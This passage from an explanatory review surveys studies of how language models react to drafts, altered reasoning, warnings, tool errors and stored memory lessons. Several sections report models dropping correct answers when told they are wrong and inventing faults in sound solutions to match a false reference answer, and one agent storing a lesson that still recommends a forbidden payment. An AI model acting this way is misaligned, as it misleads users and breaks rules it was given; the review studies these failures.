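If one solution is right and *k* are wrong, picking one at random succeeds with probability 1/(*k* + 1). That is 50% with one wrong solution, 20% with four and 7.7% with twelve. A perfect checker would always score 100%, but Gemini's accuracy fell as the number of wrong solutions grew.

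A second experiment provides evidence that Gemini did better than picking at random. The researchers always supplied five solutions but varied how many were correct, then weighted the results by how often each mix would arise from five ordinary attempts. Picking one of five ordinary attempts at random, or ignoring them all and trying again, would be right as often as a single attempt. Gemini's accuracy on the two problems was about 40 percentage points higher than a single attempt's, so it must have recognised correct solutions or combined good parts of several. With only two problems and 30 calls per mix, the size of the gain is uncertain.

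Bateni and colleagues also work out what imperfect selection means for a system that repeatedly combines solutions in pairs. Suppose each solution is correct with probability *x*, independently of the other. Suppose also that the model succeeds with probability *q* if at least one of the two is correct, and never if both are wrong. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − *x*)², so the next generation is correct with probability

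*q*(1 − (1 − *x*)²).

The process settles where this equals *x*, at *x* = 2 − 1/*q*. With *q* = 0.9, repeated combination can reach about 89%. With *q* = 0.6 it can reach only 33%, and with *q* below 0.5 every round makes the solutions worse. A modest difference in how well models select good drafts can therefore determine whether more rounds help or harm.

### Recovering from a wrong step

Models look much more robust in von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The researchers took correct traces from nine open reasoning models, cut them off at five points from 10% to 90% of the way through, and changed the text before the cut. They then had the same model continue each changed trace eight times, and counted a recovery if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

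There were seven kinds of change:

- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a line of reasoning about an unrelated topic

Most models recovered from changes to their reasoning almost every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often, and early changes did more harm than late ones. One inserted passage was the false claim that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives the same result as putting a 5 in front of it and subtracting 10. The model continued "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. The two strongest models recovered more than 99% of the time, even after five wrong steps interspersed with their own reasoning.

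Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt such as "Wait" are central to recovery. In untouched traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose just after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. The paraphrase instead removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change.

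But a paraphrase changes more than the amount of doubt. The researchers tested doubt more directly on the logic problems by adding the word "Wait" after each change. Recovery from unrelated reasoning rose by 7 to 21 points, but recovery from wrong steps and invented facts rose by only about one point or less, though the models may have had little room to improve on these. This is good evidence that doubt helps a model return to the problem after a digression, and weaker evidence that it helps the model find a mistake.

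Recovery can also make reasoning traces much longer. An inserted Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled the length of the trace on average, and a wrong step lengthened it by 41% to 68%, depending on where the step was inserted. Much of the increase from wrong steps comes from one model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, whose traces grew about fivefold even after a correct step. Among the other eight models, a wrong step lengthened the trace by 9% to 32%.

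### Solving afresh, reading the steps or comparing answers

A model can judge a draft by writing its own solution or by looking for faults in the steps. Models that write their own solution tend to reject correct solutions to hard problems, but Zhou and colleagues found that how many wrong solutions their models caught depended mainly on which model had written them. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on that number.

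Weaker models make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a reader can notice without solving the problem. Stronger models tend to carry an early mistake through consistently, so each later step follows from the one before. On hard maths problems, even the better checkers levelled off at about 65% balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often they accept correct solutions and how often they reject wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues used drafts of this hard-to-check kind, written by the strongest open models for problems those models could not reliably solve.

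A third approach is to compare a solution's conclusion with a reference answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how a reference answer affects the search for errors. They collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from three frontier models. Of these solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 had a right answer but a mistake in the reasoning. Eight models, one of which had written a third of the solutions, then looked for the first wrong step, with or without a reference answer that the prompt described as known to be correct.

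| Result | No reference answer | True reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy at detecting an error | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Names the first wrong step exactly | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Names a later step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Misses the error or names no step | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Giving the models the reference answer helped them detect errors far more than it helped them find the first wrong step. The gain in detection came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the models caught 30 percentage points more of the errors. When the final answer was right but the reasoning contained a mistake, they caught 8 points fewer, which could be due to chance. The prompt included a warning that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

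The researchers then supplied false reference answers without changing the solutions. When a solution's final answer was wrong, they presented that answer as correct. With this false reference, the share of these solutions that seven models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a model with no reference answer had located the exact first wrong step. Given the false answer, the model accepted the solution in 98 of those cases, compared with two when given the true answer.

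When false references contradicted sound solutions, the share of those solutions that the models flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, so they were finding faults in correct work to explain the mismatch. Stronger models also depended on the reference. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference, but 19% when the false reference agreed with those answers.

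A model has good reason to rely on an answer that it is told is correct, but a false step is still false, and these models had often already found it. The exact location of a first error is uncertain, since the two independent sets of labels agreed on it only 51% of the time when both named a step. The comparisons with false references are more reliable because the solution stays the same.

### Why some errors spread and others do not

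Problem difficulty explains part of the contrast between wrong drafts and wrong steps. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models had solved, so a model could usually redo a suspicious step. Cheng and colleagues used problems on which even the best open models sometimes failed, so a model often had no reliable solution of its own to use instead.

An older study, *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that difficulty is not the whole explanation. It added a wrong equation to maths questions as the user's "initial thoughts". One example gave the area of a trapezium as the difference between its parallel sides multiplied by its depth. The table covers only questions that each model had already answered correctly.

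| Model | No equation | Wrong equation | Wrong equation, told to correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.2% | 33.6% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 98.2% | 84.6% | 93.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 could solve these problems, and it recovered most of its accuracy when told in the prompt that the user might be wrong. It had probably treated the equation as part of the task. A model has not been asked to use the wrong steps in its own trace, which may be another reason why it recovers from them more easily.

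The position of the error matters too. A wrong equation at the start affects every later step, and Feng and colleagues found that a correction restored the most accuracy when they inserted it early. Von Recum and colleagues also found early changes the most harmful. But an error at the end can also do harm if it is in the result. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed one digit in the final product of a long multiplication and showed the reasoning to DeepSeek-R1 as its previous thought. The model worked through the multiplication again, reached the last addition with the right numbers, and wrote down the altered total.

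That total was wrong by one million in about 160 trillion, so it looked right at a glance. When Cui and colleagues changed more digits, models generally resisted the error better. They tested few problems, including only six word problems, on models that are now old. But the pattern agrees with experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which agents caught far more wrong results when the sign was also wrong. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' findings on coherent mistakes. By contrast, the false fact about multiplying by 9 fails on almost any number a model tries.

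None of these studies varied difficulty, position and plausibility separately on the same problems, so the relative importance of the three factors is unknown. A direct test would insert a strong model's natural mistake on a hard problem as a single step, then compare the result with that of showing the whole draft. Until someone runs this test, it is probably safer to retry a failed hard problem without the old draft, at least for models like GPT-OSS-20B that do better with independent attempts and worse with revision.

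## Wrong warnings, and models that drop whatever is flagged

A model can obey a short warning such as "The answer is not B" without any reasoning, by crossing out B and choosing from the remaining options. Suppose the triangle problem offers 7, 9.4, 11.4 and 13. A warning against 9.4 steers the model away from the Pythagorean mistake whether or not it looks at the angle, so a better score is not evidence that the model checked the warning. If the warning is against 7, the correct answer, a model that drops whatever is flagged will always be wrong.

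### When crossing out pays

A model that guesses among four options is right 1/4 of the time. A correct warning removes a wrong option and lifts its chance to 1/3. A wrong warning removes the right answer and drops its chance to 0. If a share *r* of the warnings is correct, a model that always crosses out the flagged option has an accuracy of

*r* × 1/3 + (1 − *r*) × 0 = *r*/3.

This is higher than 1/4 only if more than three quarters of the warnings are correct. A source that flags options at random is already right 75% of the time, because three of the four options are wrong. With *k* options the threshold is 1 − 1/*k*, or 90% for ten options. In an open-ended question, a correct warning barely helps because it rules out only one of many possible answers, while a wrong one still makes the model drop the right answer.

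A model with some knowledge of the question has more reason to resist a warning. Suppose it gives A a 70% probability and each of the other three options 10%, and a source whose warnings are right 90% of the time warns against A. If A is correct, the source flags it with probability 0.1. If A is wrong, and the source picks at random among the three wrong options when its warning is right, it flags A with probability 0.9/3 = 0.3. The weights become 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for A and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for each of the others. A's probability falls to 44%, but each of the others has only 19%, so the model should keep A. It should drop A only if it started out less than 50% sure.

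In the earlier Bayes calculation, the same model should switch to B when a source that is right only 80% of the time endorses B. A warning is weaker evidence because it doesn't name a replacement.

### A test with three kinds of warning

To tell whether a model checks a warning or just crosses out the flagged answer, a tester can warn it against the right answer, against a wrong one, and about something unrelated. For the triangle, the unrelated warning might be about converting miles to kilometres. The wrong answer should be one the model gave on its own, because a warning against an option it had already rejected leaves it nothing to correct.

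The table shows what to expect on questions with four options.

| Model | Its right answer flagged | Its wrong answer flagged | Unrelated warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses out whatever is flagged | Loses the answer | Changes, and is right about one time in three if it guesses | Keeps its answer |
| Ignores warnings | Keeps the answer | Keeps the wrong answer | Keeps its answer |
| Checks without error | Keeps the answer | Changes, and is right at least one time in three | Keeps its answer |
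| Changes after any warning | Loses the answer | Changes | Changes |

Flagging only wrong answers would make the first and third models look much alike. The unrelated warning shows whether a model treats any criticism as a sign that it made a mistake. As with other hints, the test must also be rerun without a warning.

### Telling a model that its answer is wrong

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the product of a chemical reaction and then challenged its answers. The model learned first from explanations by a larger model, Kimi K3, then from its own successful attempts, and finally from pairs of its attempts, where training favoured the correct one. Its accuracy on 5,000 test reactions rose from 1% to 43%.

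After each stage, the model answered every reaction question and then received a second message, whether or not its answer was right. In one version, the researchers told the model that its answer was incorrect and asked for the correct product. In a neutral version, they asked it to review its work and either keep or change its answer. As a further control, they asked the question again from scratch.

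| Outcome | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is right | 28.7% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| Right answers lost, neutral review | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Right answers lost, told "incorrect" | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% |
| Right answers lost, fresh attempt | 41.8% | 28.0% | 25.1% |
| Wrong answers fixed, neutral review | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Wrong answers fixed, told "incorrect" | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
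| Wrong answers fixed, fresh attempt | 17.2% | 17.7% | 17.4% |

When told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. Attributing the verdict to an evaluator gave similar results. The neutral review changed few answers, so a request to reconsider cannot explain the loss of right answers.

Aneesh and colleagues argue that an ideal model would ignore these messages because they contain no information about the reaction. That is a little too strict, as a reliable source's verdict is evidence even without reasons. Most of the warnings were correct, since the model's first answers were wrong 58% to 71% of the time, but the warnings still lowered its accuracy. At the rates seen in the final stage, warnings would help only if about 83% of them were correct, because a wrong warning lowers accuracy five times as much as a correct one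 raises it.

The model doesn't even rule out its flagged answer effectively. Fresh attempts fixed about 17% of the mistakes, and the model should have fixed at least as many if it had ruled out the flagged product and solved the problem again. It may have kept many wrong answers or replaced them with other wrong ones, but these figures do not distinguish the two. The prompt also made the task harder than it looks, because it asked the model to work out where its reasoning went wrong after the chat software had removed that reasoning and left only the answer.

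Compared with the neutral review, the "incorrect" message lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after stage 1 and by 9.2 after stage 3. The researchers conclude that training made the model more fragile, but the model lost right answers and fixed wrong ones at almost the same rates after both stages. Applying the stage 1 rates to the model's first answers at stage 3 gives a 9.2-point drop from the accuracy of those answers, close to the actual drop of 9.7. Most of the increase therefore comes from the model having more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix after stage 3.

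Training reduced the share of right answers that the model lost when it simply tried again, from 41.8% to 25.1%. Its response to criticism did not improve as much, and after stage 3 it lost more right answers when told they were wrong than when it simply tried again.

One possible reason is that the training examples rarely showed a model revising its reasoning. Only 11% of Kimi K3's explanations contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". After the "incorrect" message, the trained model used such phrases much more often in its reasoning, but its accuracy fell. The researchers tested feedback on only one training run of this 8-billion-parameter model, so larger models may respond differently.

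### Correct warnings with the wrong diagnosis

A warning can correctly flag an answer as wrong but give the wrong reason. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested this with seven open models playing students who had made a mistake in mathematics. One student calculates 182 − 125 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column and gets 63 instead of 57.

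A simulated teacher then gave one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the student's actual misconception, in this case failing to borrow from the tens column. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception from the same area of mathematics. For generic feedback, the teacher said only that the answer was wrong. The table shows how often four of the models changed to the correct answer on a set of arithmetic problems.

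| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% |

The "selective flip score" is the first column minus the average of the last two. It is 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.02 for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant hardly changed the scores.

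Recovering after irrelevant advice is a failure when a model is simulating a student, because a real student with a misconception would probably not recover. It mostly helps when the goal is to solve the problem. The stronger models redid the problem after any criticism, and they were able to solve it. In one case, a Qwen model received misaligned feedback and still corrected itself by recalling that absolute values cannot be negative, a fact that was in the targeted feedback but not in the feedback it received. The two Llama models depended more on the details of the feedback, and even advice about the wrong misconception helped them more than being told only that their answer was wrong.

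These models fixed far more mistakes than the chemistry model, probably because they already knew how to solve the problems. A low correction rate can therefore reflect a lack of ability as well as a poor response to warnings. The models in the previous section also varied in how much they gained from being told that a draft was wrong.

The student's answer was always wrong in this study, so the criticism was always right about that. The results therefore don't show whether the same models would keep a right answer after irrelevant criticism. A model that recalculates would keep it, but the results can't be used to distinguish that model from one that changes its answer after any warning.

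Do and colleagues also trained two small models to change their answers only when the feedback fitted the misconception. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on the arithmetic set by 0.555. Models can evidently learn to respond to a warning's content, but these two learned to keep a wrong answer when the advice did not fit.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

When an agent's tool call fails, the software usually adds the call and its error message to the prompt as a warning, so that the agent can avoid the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this warning can make small models more likely to repeat the failed call.

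The study used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan made each failed call by altering a correct one, for example by dropping an argument or misspelling the tool's name. He then measured the log-probability of the model writing that exact call in three situations:

- *L*₀, before any attempt;
- *L*ₙ, after the prompt recorded the call with a neutral reply, such as "Call recorded";
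- *L*₁, after the prompt recorded the call with its error message.

The copying effect is *L*ₙ − *L*₀, the change from having the call in the prompt. The meaning effect is *L*₁ − *L*ₙ, the further change from learning that it failed. Their sum is the total change, *L*₁ − *L*₀. If error messages worked as intended, the meaning effect would be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying effect.

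The first two columns of figures below are in nats, the units of natural logarithms. The next two show the probability of the failed call among four candidate calls, one of which is correct.

| Model | Copying effect | Meaning effect | Failed call, before | Failed call, after | Repeats it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.7 | 2.2 | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.1 | 2.5 | 12% | 75% | 41% |
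| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.3 | 2.8 | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 3.3 | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.7 | 2.2 | 5% | 48% | 27% |

Copying accounts for 83% of the total on average. The error message adds a little to the total instead of counteracting the copying, perhaps because it repeats the names of the tool and the argument. The total is about one nat per word fragment of the call, which multiplies the odds of each fragment by about 2.8. The last column shows how often the model would reproduce the failed call exactly if it always chose the most likely next fragment. The average is 19%, but nearly all of it comes from the three SmolLM2 models.

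Copying also helps the correct call, which shares most of its text with the failed one. But the correct call gained only 4.3 nats on average, compared with 17.4 for the failed one, so the failed call became more likely relative to the correct one.

Gumaan found the same pattern when three of the models repaired short Python programs. The meaning effect was slightly negative, so the error messages pushed the models away from the faulty program, but the copying effect was far stronger. For SmolLM2-360M, the meaning effect was −0.7 nats and the copying effect was 71 nats. The models may therefore respond to the meaning of an error message to some extent and still become more likely to repeat the error.

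Neither a longer error message with a suggested correction nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls clearly changed the log-probability of the tool calls. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the error lowered the log-probability by 13.2 nats.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 tasks by itself, with up to six steps for each.

| What the software does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one |
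|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and its error message | 42% | 31% |
| Also instructs the model not to repeat it | 58% | 24% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| Keeps the record but blocks the exact call | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed call from the prompt caused the most repetition because the model always chose the most likely next token, so the same prompt produced the same call. Retrying without the old draft seems safer for models like GPT-OSS-20B, but it only makes sense if generation involves some randomness.

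Blocking the exact call nearly ended the repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one run, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The instruction was the only change that clearly raised the number of solved tasks, although it had no clear effect on repetition. With only 24 tasks, we can't tell why.

These small models tend to repeat what a warning flags, whereas the chemistry model tends to drop it. Model size may partly explain the difference, since the effect per fragment shrinks from 1.21 nats in the smallest SmolLM2 model to 0.71 in the largest. Gumaan tested no models above 1.7 billion parameters and cautions against extending the trend. Cheng and colleagues found with the Game of 24 that larger models can still borrow from text that they identify as wrong.

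### Warnings drawn from past failures

A warning stored after one task may flag the correct method in another as a mistake. The system in *CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, 2026) rewrites past failures as warnings about the current task before passing them to the model solving that task.

1. The model attempts a set of training tasks, with up to three tries each. The system discards tasks solved on the first try. For the rest, it stores a failed attempt, the model's explanation of the failure, and the next attempt, which may or may not have succeeded.
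2. For a new task, the system looks up similar stored tasks and picks one that the model eventually solved and one that it did not.
3. A copy of the model, fine-tuned for this job, reads both cases with the new task and lists up to six likely mistakes.
4. The solver receives this list instead of the old cases. If it fails, it tries again with a list based on another pair of cases.

The prompts used to create the third step's training examples address the risk of misapplied hints. The coding prompt instructs the model to account for differences between the tasks, and the maths prompt tells it not to list valid steps as mistakes. The prompt for questions that require several documents describes an unsolved case as evidence that "may be incomplete or mistaken".

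In one example, a program had to remove every number that occurs more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. The first version kept one copy of the 2. The list of likely mistakes included judging an element's frequency by its first occurrence, and the revised program counted all the elements before removing any. The model can check its own code for the mistake this warning describes, whereas a warning like "the answer is not B" only lets it rule out B.

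The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. ParamMem is a similar system that writes its advice from the new task alone and gives the solver retrieved examples separately.

| Method | Competition maths | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Questions across documents (MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 79.4% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Retries with the model's own reflections | 86.5% | 50.4% | 73.3% |
| ParamMem | 93.8% | 56.4% | 83.5% |
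| CoMem | 94.7% | 59.7% | 85.6% |

CoMem beats ParamMem by only one to three points here, and with the smaller Qwen3-4B it scores two points lower on MuSiQue. Much of the gain over a direct answer comes from retries, since CoMem allows up to five attempts and then up to five more with a similar solved example.

The retries also limit the harm from wrong warnings. The solver gets feedback after each attempt, stops if it succeeds, and otherwise receives another list. A false warning may waste only one attempt, whereas it could make an agent with a single chance fail the task. Shen and colleagues measure final success, so their results don't show how often an action listed as a mistake was correct. Putting deliberately false items on some of the lists would show whether the solver checks them.

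Advice about how to do a task can also mislead, even if it doesn't call anything wrong. An agent told how to query a database may skip looking at sample rows and miss that the values are not in the form it expects. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) includes two database tasks with process hints and clearer column names, intended to be slightly easier than the standard ones. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B solved all 30 versions of one task in each of eight runs, but never more than three of the 30 versions of the other. We can't tell from these scores whether the hints helped or hurt, because the column names changed as well. A direct test would give agents the same database with and without the hint and count how often they look at the data before writing a query.

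## Lessons from an agent's memory that are wrong or do not fit

An agent with a memory writes many of its own hints. These lessons can be false, fit only the task they came from, or go out of date, even when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. The agent usually reads a lesson without the record of the run that produced it, so it has little to check the lesson against.

### From a run to a lesson

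Memory systems differ in their details, but most follow the same steps.

1. The agent attempts a task, and the software saves its actions and observations.
2. A test or another model labels the run a success or a failure.
3. A language model reads the run and its label, then writes one or more short lessons.
4. The software adds the lessons to a store, or has the model rewrite the store to include them.
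5. When a new task arrives, the software puts lessons into the prompt. It may include all of them or only those from similar tasks.

The third step involves guesswork, because the label does not show which action decided the outcome. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. The payment fails, and the agent blames the order of its steps. It stores advice to reorder them and retry, so the lesson still recommends the forbidden payment.

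Zhu and colleagues call a lesson a "self-confirmation trap" if it presents an error from the agent's run as correct. Three people checked lessons from customer-service tasks in which at least one run had failed. Of the lessons stored after an agent simply reflected on its own run, 22% were traps.

The researchers reduced this to 5% with a method called Execute-Distill-Verify. Two models attempt each task twice, a third compares the four runs and proposes lessons, and both of the first two must approve a lesson before it enters the memory. In a test on a fixed set of proposed lessons, of which 80% were correct, this vote removed 88% of the wrong lessons but also 18% of the correct ones.

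### Lessons from bad luck

A lesson can also be wrong because the outcome it is based on was due to chance. Suppose a tool has worked in 180 of its last 200 runs and then fails once. Its success rate falls from 90% to 89.6%, which is no reason to switch to a tool that works 60% of the time.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents would switch away from the more reliable of two tools after it failed by chance. In each of 256 invented tasks, a log of at least 180 runs per tool showed which was more reliable. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed, and wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the result of that run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

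Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it. The table shows the six models with the clearest effect. The last two columns show the results after Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing lessons. One version used the same neutral instructions after successes and failures, and let the writer report that nothing needed to change. The other added a note to judge the decision by what was known at the time.

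| Model | Lesson from the failure | Irrelevant note | Lesson, neutral instructions | Lesson, with added note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

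Some of these switches are defensible, because a recent failure may mean the tool is down. The lesson raised the rate of worse choices by 18 percentage points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent, but by only 4 points when it included a statement that they were. Still, the lesson added no evidence about the tools beyond the log and the reported result, and models given an irrelevant note hardly ever switched.

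The models did not simply obey the lesson. When Nakayashiki showed them the same lesson after a successful run, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Kimi K3 also never followed a bare instruction to use the worse tool, although its own lessons sometimes led it to do so. In three lessons that Nakayashiki prints, the advice is to switch tools after an error within a run, which is reasonable, but the model applied it to its first choice of tool in the next run.

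Lessons drawn from lucky successes did much less damage. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time when given the lesson and 0.3% of the time when given an irrelevant note.

### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Correct solutions can also turn into bad lessons if a model keeps rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, which require the solver to infer a rule from examples. The model solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its memory after each. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles was 52.6%. When the model saw all the solutions in a single update, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

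The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved. They also ran ten trials on 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least once in ten attempts. On these puzzles, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of memory updates.

To find out what caused the loss, the researchers limited what the model could see or change during an update.

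| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites old lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but does not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, and cannot see the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original solutions and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Old lessons seem to distort new ones even when the model leaves the old text unchanged. But hiding the old lessons did not recover all the lost accuracy, so the model must also lose something useful when it first summarises a solution. It often leaves out the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a simulated household, for example, lessons about moving an object misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first.

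Stronger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. When the researchers gave coding agents full control of their memory, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory.

### How often a lesson is to blame

Lee and colleagues investigated why agents with memory failed 355 times on tasks that the same agents had solved in all three attempts without it. The tasks included household chores, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, phone apps and customer service. A language model compared each failure with a successful run and identified where the two diverged. The model attributed a failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to a stored item or its actions followed one.

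| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong item | 70 | 20% |
| It applied a valid item outside its scope | 41 | 12% |
| It misread or misused a valid item | 45 | 13% |
| It followed a valid item but missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to the memory | 171 | 48% |

The agent had followed a stored item in 184 of the failures, or 52%. In one case, a lesson advised replying by text with the information a contact had asked for. In a later task, a contact sent a message asking for an Amazon order and a payment request, but did not ask for a reply. The agent did both and also texted a confirmation, and it failed the task because the extra message changed the phone's records.

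The type of mistake varied with the memory system. ExpeL, which stores general rules, had 101 failures, 31 of which came from wrong memory items. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures from successful runs, had 68 failures, only two of which came from wrong items. In another 24, the agent applied a valid procedure outside its scope or misused it.

These counts do not show how many of the failures the memory caused, because an agent can fail by chance on a task it has solved three times.

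The regression rate was 9.7% for a plain rerun without memory, 6.5% with lessons alone, and 4.5% with WikiTrace, a system by Lee and colleagues that links each lesson to the run it came from. Both kinds of memory therefore prevented more failures on these tasks than they caused.

Lee and colleagues call the difference from a plain rerun the excess. Only a positive excess would show that a memory system does harm overall on these tasks, and the excess is −5.2 points for WikiTrace and −3.2 for lessons alone. Individual lessons could still cause failures if other lessons prevent more of them. To find out what a particular lesson does, a tester has to change only that lesson.

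### Removing or correcting a wrong lesson

Zhu and colleagues ran such a test on customer-service tasks. They chose cases where the memory system had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. They kept, removed or corrected that lesson, left the other retrieved lessons unchanged, and ran the agent 60 times in each condition.

| Wrong lesson | Agent makes the error | Agent completes the task |
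|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Removing the lesson reduced the error rate from 50% to 30%, which is good evidence that the lesson caused some of the errors. If the researchers had counted only the runs in which the agent saw the lesson and made the error, they would have blamed the lesson for many errors that would have happened anyway.

The 20-point reduction is an uncertain estimate, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 37 points if the runs are treated as independent. Correcting the lesson appears to work better than removing it, but with 60 runs per condition the difference could be due to chance. The cases were also chosen because the retrieved lesson was wrong, so they don't show how often agents retrieve wrong lessons.

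### Old solutions to new problems

Other lessons are true but misapplied. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MemDev-Bench* by having a coding agent solve tasks from the histories of real software projects. The agent solved a project's earlier tasks in order while one of five memory systems recorded notes. It then used those notes on a later task.

The researchers read the agent's failed runs on 76 tasks that it had solved three times out of three without memory. They found 115 failures in which the memory had visibly shaped the faulty decision or edit. These fell into four overlapping groups:

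- The agent reused a solution whose assumptions did not hold for the new task.
- It applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage.
- It made changes that the old solution suggested but the new task did not need.
- It kept following the memory after tests or other evidence contradicted it.

The agents' most common mistake was using an old solution in the wrong place, often after finding the right files. The least common was ignoring contrary evidence. In general, the agents treated a remembered solution as the answer without checking whether it suited the current code.

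Adding unrelated tasks to the history seemed to make results slightly worse. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the average harm rate across the five systems rose from 2.5% to 3.7%, and the success rate fell from 94.9% to 93.5%. But the agent without memory succeeded only 94.0% of the time, and Chen and colleagues give no harm rate for rerunning it without memory. The small rise could be due to chance, so the inspected failures are better evidence of harm than these averages.

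*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a memory system that stores each lesson with the conditions for using it. When an action fails, the system returns to the same starting point and tries up to four small edits. It stores an edit only if a test shows that the edit improves the result. For example, a database query for people aged "at least 18" might wrongly use "age > 18". The system tries "age >= 18", gets a better result, and stores the correction with the condition that the request must include the boundary value.

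The researchers then gave agents look-alike tasks, in which the familiar correction is wrong. For example, a request for people "strictly above 18" needs the original ">". Memory made the outcome worse in 27.6% of cases with ReasoningBank, an existing system that stores general strategies, and in 11.8% with CounterMem. The two systems differ in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the conditions helped. But when Pu and colleagues removed the conditions from CounterMem, its rate rose to 34.2%.

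CounterMem's software filters lessons by their conditions before the model sees them, and a separately trained program then decides whether to offer one, so the model may not do most of the checking. These steps protect the agent, but they are not evidence that a language model will check the conditions of a lesson in its prompt.

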